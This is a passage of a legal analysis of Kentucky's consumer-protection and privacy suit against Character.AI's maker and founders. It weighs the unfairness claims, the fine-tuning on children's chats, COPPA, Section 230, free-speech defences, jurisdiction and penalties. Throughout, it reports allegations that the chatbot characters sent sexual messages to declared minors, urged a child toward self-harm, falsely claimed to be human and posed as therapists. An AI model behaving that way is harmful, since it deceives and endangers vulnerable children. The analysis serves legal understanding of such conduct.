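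The state's best reply is that the same conduct can break two laws. If a manufacturer knowingly sells a dangerous toy to children, an injured child can seek compensation and the attorney general can try to stop the sales. The Product Liability Act covers actions brought for or on account of personal injury, death or property damage, but Coleman is seeking an injunction, penalties and the surrender of profits rather than compensation for anyone's injuries. The Camaro decision also helps him, because the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld a KCPA verdict without requiring proof of common-law fraud on the same facts.

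That reply works best if the Commonwealth identifies what the company did and why it was unfair, and uses "defective" only as a description. An allegation that the model sometimes produced harmful text sounds like a product defect, while an allegation that the company knew users who said they were minors were receiving sexual messages and kept the chats open sounds like a business practice. The Commonwealth would still need evidence to satisfy the KCPA's own test.

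The product language still supports Kentucky's argument that the company is responsible for a system it designed and isn't just hosting other people's speech, which matters to the Section 230 defence. The objection is therefore more likely to narrow the unfairness claim than to defeat it, especially if Judge Shepherd lets Kentucky rewrite its allegations around particular decisions.

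## Was the use of children's data unlawful?

Kentucky also alleges that children confided in the characters, and that the company stored what they wrote and used it to improve its model and sell subscriptions without asking their parents. These allegations best fit count two, which alleges an unfair practice under the KCPA, though the public complaint offers little evidence about training. Counts three and four rely on privacy laws and are much weaker.

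### How could a child's chat become training data?

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that long conversations led children to disclose their names, ages and preferences, and details about their emotions and health. The company had to store some of this, because a character can't continue a story without the earlier messages. But Kentucky alleges that the company also used chats, declared ages and data about each session for analytics, personalisation and "monetization".

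The claim that the company kept intimate chats is well supported. When 40 attorneys general raised concerns in the bankruptcy, the Illinois Attorney General said the company had collected private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The states' investigation had identified "potential" privacy violations, which is not a finding that the company broke the law.

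The training allegation is about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected set of examples. Suppose a 12-year-old tells a character that she is being bullied. She keeps talking after an affectionate reply but leaves after a dull one. A developer could turn many such exchanges into examples of better and worse replies, then adjust the model's internal numbers to make the better ones more likely. Removing the influence of one child's chats afterwards would be hard, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

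Kentucky accuses Character.AI of "participatory finetuning" without consent. The state puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't define it or cite a source. The phrase seems to mean that users help build the model by chatting with it, whether or not they realize it.

Kentucky's complaint doesn't cite any documents where it alleges that Character.AI trained its models on children's chats. The investor a16z predicted that companies would feed user engagement back into their models, which makes the allegation plausible, but a16z didn't mention children. A company can also exclude some users' chats from training, so Kentucky would need records showing that children's chats were used.

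The connection to subscriptions is easier to see, because the paid tier gives characters a longer memory and stored conversations are therefore part of what subscribers buy. But someone who pays for a character to remember more presumably expects the company to keep the chats. That expectation is a weaker justification for using them to train a model for everyone else.

### What did the company tell users?

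In count one, Kentucky alleges that the defendants "concealed material facts" about their use of children's data and "retroactively" repurposed users' data for fine-tuning. Both allegations depend on what the privacy policy said when the company collected the chats, but the public complaint doesn't quote or cite any version of that policy. It also doesn't say when the training began or whether the company changed its terms first, so readers can't tell from the complaint whether the repurposing was retroactive.

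If the policy said plainly that chats could train the model, the concealment claim would be very weak. Kentucky would have a better argument if the policy used a vague phrase such as "to improve our services", because a parent might take it to mean fixing bugs. The claim would be strongest if an early policy ruled out training and the company later trained on chats collected under that policy. The FTC brought a similar case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for applying a revised privacy policy to data it had already collected.

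Even a clear policy wouldn't be enough to defeat count two, because a child who accepts the terms hasn't obtained a parent's permission, and contract law has long let minors back out of most agreements.

### Was it unfair to use the chats?

In count two, Kentucky alleges that the defendants knew the service would attract children under 13, failed to keep them out or ask their parents, and then profited from what the children disclosed. Much of this resembles the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which applies to online services directed to children under 13, or whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. Operators must generally notify parents and obtain "verifiable" consent before collecting a child's personal information. To verify consent, a service might require a card payment or a signed form.

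Kentucky borrows this standard but disclaims any federal claim. It says the federal laws it mentions only help to show the "duty, policy or standards" behind its state claims. Courts are used to this kind of argument; a judge in a negligence case, for example, can consult a building code even if nobody is suing under it. Coleman also included the disclaimer because he wants to keep the case in Frankfort, and state attorneys general can enforce COPPA only in federal court.

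COPPA helps Kentucky most with children under 13. The characters from *Bluey* and *Paw Patrol* matter because the FTC considers a service's subject matter and use of animated characters when deciding whether it is directed to children. The company can reply that it runs a general entertainment service on which most registered users are adults. COPPA doesn't usually require such a service to check everyone's age, so Kentucky goes further than federal law in count two when it faults the company for lacking "identity-verification mechanisms". COPPA also overrides inconsistent state liability, which makes the identity-verification part of the count riskier than the part about parental consent.

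COPPA's parental-consent rule applies only to children under 13, so it wouldn't have covered the chats of Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he started using the service. For teenagers, Kentucky would have to rely on its broader allegation that it is unconscionable to exploit minors' vulnerabilities and monetise their data.

The state also needs to explain what injury the use of children's data caused. It alleges "substantial injury" without describing it. The company can argue that a child loses nothing when her chat becomes one of millions of training examples, and may even get a better product. Kentucky could respond that she loses control over her secrets and risks having them exposed. That is a real harm, but a judge might not consider it substantial without evidence that secrets were exposed.

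A more serious injury would be that training on children's chats made the characters better at holding children's attention, and so contributed to the harms in count one. Kentucky cites Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina, who said on *60 Minutes* that AI's flattering design uses children's data to keep them engaged. This is an expert's general observation, so to prove the point about Character.AI, Kentucky would need to compare the model's behaviour before and after training on such chats.

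Examining children's chats makes it easier for a company to detect suicidal messages, and real examples can help it build better filters. Kentucky's claim would be stronger if it separated these safety uses from training meant to make characters more engaging.

Kentucky's best argument that the practice was unconscionable is about how the company obtained the data. A character offers friendship, a lonely child responds with secrets, and the company profits from them without her parents' knowledge. Few apps that collect children's data encourage children to confide in them this way. The company could answer that the characters were there to entertain, and that the child would have had the same conversation even if the company hadn't used it for training. Records showing that managers sought out minors' emotional disclosures would largely defeat that answer. Without such records, count two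 might survive a motion to dismiss but would be hard to win at trial.

### Does the new privacy law apply?

The KCDPA gives people rights over their personal data and limits what companies can do with it. According to Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025), the act covers companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Kentucky consumers in a calendar year. The threshold falls to 25,000 for companies that make more than half their revenue from selling personal data, but nothing in the complaint suggests that Character Technologies did.

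Kentucky's proportional share of the 21 million US accounts would be more than 210,000, so the company probably met the threshold unless over half of those were duplicates. Coleman estimated "tens of thousands" of Kentucky users, but he was describing people who actively log on. Dormant accounts count too, because the Act treats storage as processing.

#### Did Kentucky sue too early?

The most serious problem with count three is its timing. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Enforcement authority of Attorney General* (2024), only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and he must give a company 30 days' written notice "prior to initiating any action". The notice must identify the provisions he alleges "have been or are being violated". If the company fixes the problem within 30 days and promises in writing not to repeat it, he can't sue for damages. Otherwise he can seek up to $7,500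 for each continued violation.

Coleman sued only a week after the Act took effect. Even if he had sent a notice on the first day, the notice period would have had more than three weeks left, and an earlier notice couldn't truthfully have described a current violation. The public complaint doesn't mention any notice.

Kentucky avoids part of the problem by asking only for a declaration and an injunction. It alleges that the defendants' data practices "will violate" the Act "upon its effective date", which had already passed. The state probably wrote those words in 2025 and didn't update them. In its motion to seal the complaint, filed the same day, it describes the practices as already "violative" of the Act.

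Kentucky can argue that a request to prevent future violations isn't an "action for violation", so the notice rule doesn't apply. The text makes this difficult because the KCPA lets the attorney general sue someone who "is about to" break it, while the KCDPA uses similar words only for his power to demand information. Judge Shepherd could dismiss count three but leave Coleman free to give notice and bring the claim again. Coleman may have sent a notice since January, which would strengthen an amended claim.

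The timing also makes count three hard to apply to the founders. The Act's main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Google had rehired Shazeer and De Freitas in 2024, more than a year before the Act took effect, and Kentucky itself calls them Character.AI's former chief executive and former president.

#### Which data would the Act protect?

The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629* defines "child" as COPPA does, so the term covers only those under 13. It treats personal data collected from a "known child" as sensitive. *Limitations on the collection and use of personal data by a controller* requires companies to follow COPPA when they process such data. The legislature left this rule unchanged when it amended the section in 2026.

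In count three, Kentucky objects to the processing of "minors'" data without parental consent. This is broader than the rule the count relies on, because the Act doesn't require parental consent for a 15-year-old. The count is also in tension with Kentucky's claim that its case doesn't depend on interpreting federal law, since a judge would have to interpret COPPA to decide whether the company had complied with the state Act.

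By January 2026 the company had ended open-ended chat for declared minors, so it was probably collecting fewer new chats from children it knew about, but it may still have been storing the old ones. Because storage is a form of processing, Kentucky could argue that keeping a known child's chats after 1 January violated the Act even if the child had stopped using the service.

Kentucky may have overlooked a better argument, one that doesn't depend on a user's age. The Act bars a company from using personal data for purposes incompatible with those it disclosed, unless the user consents. It also generally requires consent to process data indicating a mental or physical health diagnosis. If a 15-year-old told a character she had been diagnosed with depression, and the company trained on that chat without her consent, Kentucky wouldn't need to prove that anyone knew her age. Count three alleges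 inadequate disclosures but doesn't develop either point.

The company would probably rely on an exemption in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Construction of KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629*, which lets companies use data for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products". Fine-tuning improves a product, but a judge might not call it research when the result goes straight to the public. The company would have to prove that the exemption applied and that its use of the data was necessary and proportionate. That would be easier to prove for a filter that detects self-harm than for a more affectionate chatbot character.

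### What counts as knowing a child's age?

The KCDPA doesn't define "known child". On a narrow reading, the company knows a user is a child only if she gives a birth date that makes her under 13. On a broader reading, it also knows if she tells a character she is in fourth grade, since the company holds that message. The word "known" favours the narrow reading, but a judge might not let a company ignore what is in its own records.

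Kentucky's complaint contains allegations on both sides of whether the defendants knew which users were children. It alleges that they tracked use by age group, including children under 13, which suggests they knew about at least some of them. It later says the company's October 2025 plan to identify minors suggests the company did not know which users were minors. Both could be true if some children gave their real ages and others lied. The complaint doesn't explain whether the under-13 figures came from declared birth dates or from estimates.

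A rule that applies only when a company knows a user is a child can give the company a reason not to ask users' ages. If Character Technologies never learned that a user was 11, it could avoid the duties owed to a known child, but it also couldn't give her the protections it had built for minors. COPPA reduces this incentive by covering services directed to children even if the operator doesn't know a particular user's age. It is unclear whether Kentucky's Act does the same, because it refers to COPPA only for the data of a "known child".

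Better age checks also create problems. The tool introduced in late 2025 analyses chats and connected accounts, so the company has to examine more personal data to protect children. The tool also only estimates age. If it gives a user a 70% chance of being under 13, a court would have to decide whether she is now a "known child". If she is, the company may need a parent's consent to keep chats it had classified as an adult's.

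Count two largely avoids this problem, since the KCPA's ban has no known-child requirement. Kentucky can argue that Character.AI acted unfairly by inviting children to confide in its characters while making so little effort to find out which users were children. Its case would still be much stronger with proof that managers knew young children were using the service.

In its summary of the case, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit links the missing age gates and identity checks to the KCDPA claim, but Kentucky makes those allegations in count two. The difference matters because the KCDPA's rule on children's data doesn't require companies to verify anyone's age.

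### Do the older privacy laws fit a chatbot?

Count four alleges that the company processed children's data without parental consent or sufficient security. It cites two statutes written for different problems.

KRS 365.732 requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches. According to Justia's *2024 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2024), a breach is an unauthorised acquisition of data that causes, or is likely to cause, identity theft or fraud. The data must include a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or financial account details and any code needed to use them. The statute doesn't cover a child's conversation about self-harm, even though it is far more intimate than a card number. The public complaint doesn't allege a breach either, and the statute appears only in the heading of count four.

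Kentucky asks for civil penalties under this count, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) says the breach statute doesn't provide for enforcement by regulators. Kentucky might therefore not get those penalties even if it proves a breach.

KRS 365.734 restricts what "cloud computing" companies can do with students' data, but the text published by FindLaw (2025) limits it to services "marketed and designed" to give schools access to online computing. Kentucky describes Character.AI as a consumer product designed for "interactive entertainment", and a pupil using it on a school laptop doesn't make it a school service. In count four, Kentucky refers to the duties of "cloud service providers" without mentioning schools.

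The statute might not prohibit the alleged training even if it applied. It lets providers use student data to improve or develop their services without a parent's permission, but bans using the data for advertising or "any commercial purpose". The company would argue that fine-tuning improved its service, and Kentucky would argue that the company did it to make money.

The constitutional claims are also difficult. Sections 1 and 10 of the Kentucky Constitution protect basic liberties and guard against unreasonable searches, but such provisions ordinarily restrain the government, not private companies. Kentucky cites *Kentucky New Era v. City of Hopkinsville* (2013), in which the Kentucky Supreme Court let a city withhold home addresses, identification numbers and the names of juveniles from police records that a newspaper had requested under the state's Open Records Act. The decision shows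 that Kentucky law recognizes children's privacy interests, but it concerned what a government had to disclose and didn't create a right to sue a company.

These laws may be more useful to Kentucky in count one, where paragraph 127 cites the statutes from counts three and four as evidence of the state's public policy. Kentucky could argue that lawmakers have repeatedly tried to protect children's data, so exploiting it is unfair even where no specific statute applies. The company can reply that those lawmakers chose narrow definitions and, in the KCDPA, gave businesses a chance to fix violations first. Penalising the same conduct under the KCPA would let Coleman avoid both limits.

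## What defences can the company and its founders raise?

Even if an allegation fits Kentucky's consumer or privacy laws, Character Technologies can invoke Section 230 and the First Amendment, and its founders can argue that Kentucky courts have no jurisdiction over them. No motion to dismiss is known in the Kentucky case, so these are defences the defendants could raise, based partly on their arguments in families' suits in Florida and Texas. The founders' objection to jurisdiction is probably the strongest. None of the defences is much help against the claim that the company misdescribed its own safety measures.

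The closest guide is the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) in another of Coleman's cases. Judge Kathryn Gabhart let his KCPA suit against TikTok proceed, rejecting the company's arguments on Section 230, free speech and jurisdiction. She didn't decide whether TikTok broke the law, because Kentucky judges dismiss a claim at this stage only if the plaintiff couldn't win under any facts it might prove. Her order also doesn't bind Judge Shepherd, who sits in a trial court of the same rank.

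Gabhart held that Coleman had adequately alleged an unfair practice by claiming that TikTok designed its platform to exploit young users' vulnerabilities. She mentioned substantial injury and a lack of countervailing benefits, which come from the federal test, but didn't explain what "unconscionable" adds. She also declined to make Coleman plead his claims in the extra detail that Kentucky requires for fraud.

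### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's replies?

Under Section 230, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue him but generally not the forum. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider under the statute, so a service that helps to write something can be liable for it.

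Courts usually treat a service as a co-author if it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The leading example is a 2008 federal appeals decision about Roommates.com, which required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory answers because it demanded them, but that it had not helped develop what users wrote in a blank box where they could write whatever they liked. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky adopted this test in 2014, though state judges don't have to follow it.

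Kentucky has a good argument that Character Technologies is at least a co-author of its characters' replies. If a user says she feels ugly and the bot advises her to starve herself, the user didn't write that advice. The Kentucky Attorney General adds that the company controls the model's training, settings and safety filters, and cites a *Harvard Law Review* article for the view that Section 230 "likely does not protect" AI-generated content. The company's best reply is that a model only rearranges text that other people provide, in its training data and in users' prompts. That argument suits a search engine quoting a website, but it doesn't fit a chatbot because a chatbot composes new sentences.

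The company may not want to rely on Section 230. By October 2025, no defendant in the chatbot cases had invoked it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). To use it, the company would have to argue that other people provided the characters' words, which would weaken any claim that the words are its own protected expression.

#### Characters written by users

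The question is harder when a user wrote the character. Suppose someone creates an "anorexia coach" and writes sample dialogue in which the coach insults people about their weight. If the bot repeats a sample word for word, the creator wrote the insult and the company looks more like a host. If the company's model generates a new insult based on what a child has just typed, the creator asked for insults but didn't write that one. Section 230 allows the company and the creator to both be providers of the same content.

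The company could argue that its model, like the blank box on Roommates.com, is a neutral tool that carries out its users' requests. Kentucky could answer that a blank box doesn't write anything, and that the company's training and filters determine whether the model obeys a harmful instruction. Kentucky has the better argument about replies the model composed, and its argument would be even stronger if the company's own characters gave similar replies.

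Section 230 is a more serious problem for any claim that the company left dangerous characters online. If a user wrote the public description of "Your Uncle", which Futurism found still online after a warning, Kentucky would be blaming the company for hosting someone else's words. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that AOL wasn't liable for failing to remove a user's posts promptly after a complaint, and many courts have followed it. Kentucky would do better to cite the character as evidence that the company's safety promises were false.

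Section 230 gives a company much less protection against claims over its own promises. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo couldn't sue the company for carelessly failing to remove them, but could sue over an employee's promise to remove them. Judge Gabhart cited that case for a different rule, that Section 230 doesn't bar claims about a service's design. The same appeals court's 2021 decision about a Snapchat feature that showed how fast users were travelling would have supported that rule better.

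Gabhart also found support in a November 2025 decision by the Nevada Supreme Court, which allowed state claims over TikTok's design and its statements about safety. These rulings should help Kentucky with its claims about Character.AI's safety statements and age checks. They are less useful for claims about the chats, because Coleman expressly said in the TikTok case that he was not seeking to hold the company liable for the content of users' videos. The content of the chats is a central part of his evidence against Character.AI.

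### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and a suit by a state attorney general is plainly government action. Character Technologies raised a First Amendment defence when Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued it. Courthouse News reported that the company's lawyers compared her suit with earlier suits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". They relied mainly on users' right to receive what the characters write.

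In her May 2025 *Order*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She reasoned that speech expresses an idea, and that the company had listed similar media, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when they leave decisions about content to an AI model.

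Conway therefore left the question open. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court could only question who the speaker is. Goldman also criticises Conway for relying on Barrett's opinion, which isn't binding, and for not discussing an Illinois ruling that rejected, on free speech grounds, addiction claims about the game platform Roblox.

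Goldman is probably right that courts will eventually treat most chatbot text as speech, because people read it for ideas, stories and information. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that if chatbot text weren't protected, the government could dictate what chatbots said about gender or marriage. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said that a chatbot's text comes from "a process of statistical correlation" and isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. That is a good reason to deny the model its own rights, but it doesn't rebut the argument that readers have a right to receive the text.

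Treating the output as speech wouldn't end the case, because the Constitution doesn't protect all speech equally. States can restrict children's access to sexual material that adults are free to see. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their users' ages. Goldman had argued before the decision that the First Amendment ruled out compulsory age checks online, but that argument no longer holds for sexual material.

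The law on encouraging suicide is less settled. Minnesota's highest court ruled in 2014 that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging one. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. Kentucky would argue that a bot urging a vulnerable child to self-harm is closer to the Massachusetts case.

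The company has a strong precedent for defending dark or violent fiction. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically and that juries shouldn't decide whether that was reasonable. But a judge might well see a difference between a play and a chatbot's reply to a particular child who had just mentioned a plan to die.

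### What else did the Florida court decide?

Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's product liability claims, but only where they concerned defects in the app. She pointed to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She did not treat the ideas and expressions in the chats as a product.

Coleman brings no product liability claim, but he could use the same distinction to argue that he is attacking the company's design and not its speech. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is persuasive for the chatbots' human mannerisms, which consist mostly of words, but much less so for an age check at sign-up.

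Conway also allowed Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive practices law. Garcia alleged that some characters insisted they were real people and that others posed as mental health professionals. Conway found that she had adequately alleged harm from Setzer's belief that the characters were real, but noted that she never specifically alleged he thought the therapist characters were licensed. Coleman's claim should be easier to plead, because he doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived, while a private plaintiff in Florida must show causation and actual damages.

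Garcia's unjust enrichment claim, which rests on the same idea as Kentucky's fifth count, also survived. Conway wasn't ready to say that access to the service was an adequate return for Setzer's subscription fees and personal data. Goldman objects that courts don't normally ask whether a bargain was adequate, and that almost every business keeps customer data to improve what it sells. Against Kentucky, the company could add that its users, not the state, gave it the money and data.

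The case ended before an appeals court could review these rulings. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free speech group FIRE explains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE supported an early appeal, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

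On 7 January 2026, the day before Coleman sued, Conway dismissed the case because the parties had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Legal Newsline reported that the parties released few details. In February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described the settlement as still pending, with a law firm claiming a share of it. The settlement resolved none of the legal questions, so Conway's order remains one federal trial judge's preliminary view, which Judge Shepherd can follow or ignore.

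### False marketing and a bot's words

The free speech defence is weakest against Kentucky's claims about safety statements, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A company could have a right to publish disturbing stories and still be liable for falsely telling parents that it keeps them away from children. Judge Gabhart relied on this principle in the TikTok case, although she left open whether later evidence would show that Kentucky was interfering with protected editorial choices.

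Character Technologies could argue that some of its statements weren't commercial speech. This argument is reasonable for Shazeer's podcast interviews, in which he discussed the technology and his opinions about it, but much weaker for the company's Safety Center.

A bot's claim to be human is harder to classify. Goldman considers such claims part of the service's editorial content, and compares the therapist characters to gameplay. But if a user stops role-playing to ask whether the bot is human, a false answer misinforms a customer about the service itself. A judge could reasonably treat that answer more like a salesman's lie, though neither Conway nor Gabhart had to make this distinction.

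The First Amendment defence is strongest against the claim that human-like design is unfair. In the TikTok case, Gabhart could separate features such as autoplay and notifications from the videos themselves. Character.AI's characters show affection largely through their words, so an order against this would restrict speech because of its content. Courts usually allow such a restriction only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing child suicide is clearly compelling, but a ban on affectionate characters would also affect adults and harmless conversations. Kentucky would have a much better chance with a narrower demand, such as requiring the company to interrupt a role-play when a self-declared minor mentions suicide.

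### Could the defendants move the case or have federal law displace it?

A defendant can usually remove a case to federal court if the plaintiff's claims arise under federal law, and Kentucky is right that a Section 230 defence doesn't meet that condition. But a narrow exception covers state claims that a court can't resolve without deciding a substantial federal question. Kentucky's disclaimer of federal claims is meant to keep the case outside that exception too.

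The defendants' best argument for moving the case to federal court is that counts two and three depend on the federal children's privacy law, COPPA. This argument isn't strong, because Kentucky's main deception claim doesn't depend on COPPA and federal courts seldom hear state-law claims on that basis. The defendants also can't rely on the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, because a state isn't a citizen of any state.

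Defendants generally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to remove the case to federal court. The company's bankruptcy is unlikely to give these defendants another chance to do so. Federal law allows parties to remove many claims related to a bankruptcy, but it excludes suits in which a government enforces its police or regulatory power, and Coleman's suit closely fits that description.

The defendants could also object to Franklin County as the venue. Kentucky relies on KRS 452.460, a general statute that allows suits where an injury occurred, and argues that a suit over an injury to the whole Commonwealth can be heard in Franklin County. Judge Shepherd might instead apply the KCPA's own, narrower venue rule. If Kentucky lost on venue, the case would probably move to another county rather than end.

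Federal law can also displace state law, and Section 230 expressly bars state claims inconsistent with it. As far as is known, no federal AI statute had displaced claims like Kentucky's when Coleman sued. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress that November to oppose a moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government.

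In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and the KCPA is a general consumer law that predates chatbots by decades. The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

Congress could still pass a law that displaces such claims. But Bot Mutiny reports that when the attorneys general raised concerns in the company's bankruptcy in October 2026, they reserved the right to bring enforcement actions. They evidently believed that their states' laws still applied, though this doesn't rule out a federal measure adopted in 2026 that affects those laws.

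### Can Kentucky hold the founders personally liable?

An officer isn't liable for everything a company does just because he runs it, but if he personally takes part in a wrong or directs others to commit it, he can't escape liability by saying he acted for the company. Kentucky alleges that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the conduct. The FTC has long used similar wording when suing company officers.

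The case against Shazeer is stronger than the one against De Freitas. Shazeer was chief executive, promoted the service in interviews and allegedly controlled product safety and data collection. Writing code for a language model isn't deceptive or unfair by itself, so Kentucky would need evidence that he approved misleading statements or rejected safeguards. De Freitas made none of the company statements that Kentucky mainly relies on, so the deception claim against him depends almost entirely on internal records.

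Kentucky also alleges that the defendants were one another's "alter ego" and formed a single enterprise. Courts rarely disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and they usually require proof that the owners dominated the company and misused its separate status, for example to commit fraud. Founders commonly control their start-ups, so control alone won't be enough. Character Technologies also raised $193 million in one funding round, according to Garcia's complaint, which suggests that it was a real business and not just a front for its founders.

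#### Does a Kentucky court have power over them?

Judge Shepherd needs jurisdiction over the founders before deciding whether they are liable. Kentucky's long-arm statute, KRS 454.210, lets the state's courts hear claims against people who live elsewhere if they have certain contacts with Kentucky, such as doing business there, or causing injury there while earning substantial revenue from the state. The legislature appears to have widened the statute in 2024 to cover any case that the Constitution allows. If so, the dispute will be about constitutional due process, which requires defendants to have meaningful contacts of their own with the state.

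Character Technologies will have difficulty contesting jurisdiction. It registered to do business in Kentucky, and allegedly sold subscriptions to residents and collected their data. Gabhart found jurisdiction over TikTok because it allegedly made contracts with hundreds of thousands of Kentuckians and sold advertising aimed at particular counties. Kentucky doesn't allege that Character Technologies sold local advertising, but the company's continuing paid relationships with residents are probably enough.

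The founders have a much better argument against jurisdiction, and Gabhart's order doesn't address it because Coleman sued only companies in that case. Kentucky alleges that Shazeer directed his conduct "toward the United States marketplace", including Kentucky. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory, though no majority agreed on the reasons. It held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear a worker's suit against an English manufacturer whose machine had injured him there, even though the manufacturer had sought customers across the United States.

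Individuals can still be sued in a state for work they did elsewhere. In 1984 the Supreme Court let a California court hear a libel suit against a writer and an editor in Florida, because they had produced an article about a California actress and knew it would hurt her there. Coding and launching a nationwide app is less clearly aimed at one state. Kentucky would have a stronger argument for suing Shazeer in its courts if, for example, he had approved the company's 2023 registration in Kentucky or directed marketing there.

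Kentucky alleges less about De Freitas. In a paragraph explaining why the court has jurisdiction over him, the complaint attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions and directives", which appears to be a drafting error. Judge Shepherd would probably let Kentucky correct the name, but Kentucky would still have to identify what De Freitas did that connects him to the state.

The founders have also disputed personal jurisdiction in the family cases. They sought to leave a Texas suit, arguing that they had no ties to the state, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025). In Florida, Garcia conceded that neither the state's long-arm statute nor due process gave the court jurisdiction over them directly, but argued that they were the company's alter egos. Judge Conway refused to dismiss them for the time being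 and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point.

Shazeer later renewed his motion. Garcia's lawyers replied that the founders had dominated the company and taken part in the misconduct (Mealey's, *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says*, 2025). The case settled with no known ruling on that dispute. Judge Shepherd could likewise let Kentucky gather evidence before he decides, but if the state finds no link between the founders and Kentucky, he should probably dismiss them from the case.

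#### What did their departure change?

The founders returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a deal that Garcia's complaint valued at $2.7 billion. They remain responsible for anything unlawful they did before leaving, including any part they played in the 2022 launch or the Safety Center's early 2024 statements. Their departure also has little effect on jurisdiction, which depends mainly on their conduct while they ran the company.

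But the founders left before much of Kentucky's best evidence arose. The unsealed chats and user complaints date from 2025, and other executives oversaw the safety changes that began in October 2024. To hold the founders responsible for that period, Kentucky would have to trace the later failures to decisions they made before leaving. The KCPA covers past practices, but an injunction against the founders is harder to justify because neither man now runs the service that Kentucky wants to change.

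## What could Kentucky win now that the company is bankrupt?

Kentucky could still win an injunction and a large penalty against Character Technologies, but it probably won't collect much money from the company, which has more than $50 million in debts and is selling almost everything it owns. An order against the service's next owner could do more for children. The two founders, who are not bankrupt, are a more likely source of money.

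### What can a Kentucky court order?

The Commonwealth wants a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding the defendants to continue an unlawful practice. Judge Shepherd could, for example, stop the company from advertising the service as safe for children, or require it to interrupt a role-play when a user who has said they are a minor mentions suicide.

Under KRS 367.990, a defendant who willfully breaks the KCPA can owe up to $2,000 per violation. The maximum rises to $10,000 if the defendant targeted someone aged 60 or older and should have known that the person was especially vulnerable, but the legislature set no higher rate for children. Anyone who disobeys an injunction can owe up to $25,000 per violation, but that penalty can't apply to anything described in the complaint because it covers only conduct after the order.

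Under KRS 367.200, a judge can also order restitution of money or property that people paid out because of an unlawful practice. The sum would be small because most people use Character.AI for free. If 1,000 Kentuckians had each subscribed for a year at $9.99 a month, full refunds would total about $120,000. The same section lets the judge revoke a company's authority to do business in Kentucky, but Character Technologies already lost that authority in 2024.

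### How many violations were there?

The penalty depends mostly on what counts as one violation. Suppose that 5,000 Kentucky minors used the service, which fits Coleman's estimate of "thousands", and that the state proved every violation was willful.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven company statements Kentucky mainly relies on | 7 | $14,000 |
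| Each child, once | 5,000 | $10 million |
| Ten unlawful acts towards each child | 50,000 | $100 million |

The statute penalises a willful "method, act, or practice" at a rate "per violation", but violations could be counted in more than one way. A company that publishes one misleading page has arguably engaged in one practice, however many people read it. But if each sexual message to a declared minor is a separate unlawful act, a single child's chats could contain dozens of violations.

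Kentucky's appeals courts seem to have given little guidance on how to count violations. The career college ruling also involved a web page, so it makes a court unlikely to count each day Character.AI's Safety Center was online as a separate violation. But it doesn't establish whether a court should count pages, readers or something else.

The deception claim is easier to prove than the unfairness claim, but it may produce a trivial penalty if the judge counts each statement as one violation. To get millions, Coleman would have to persuade the judge to count the consumers exposed to each statement, or prove unlawful conduct towards individual children. The company's user records could help him do either.

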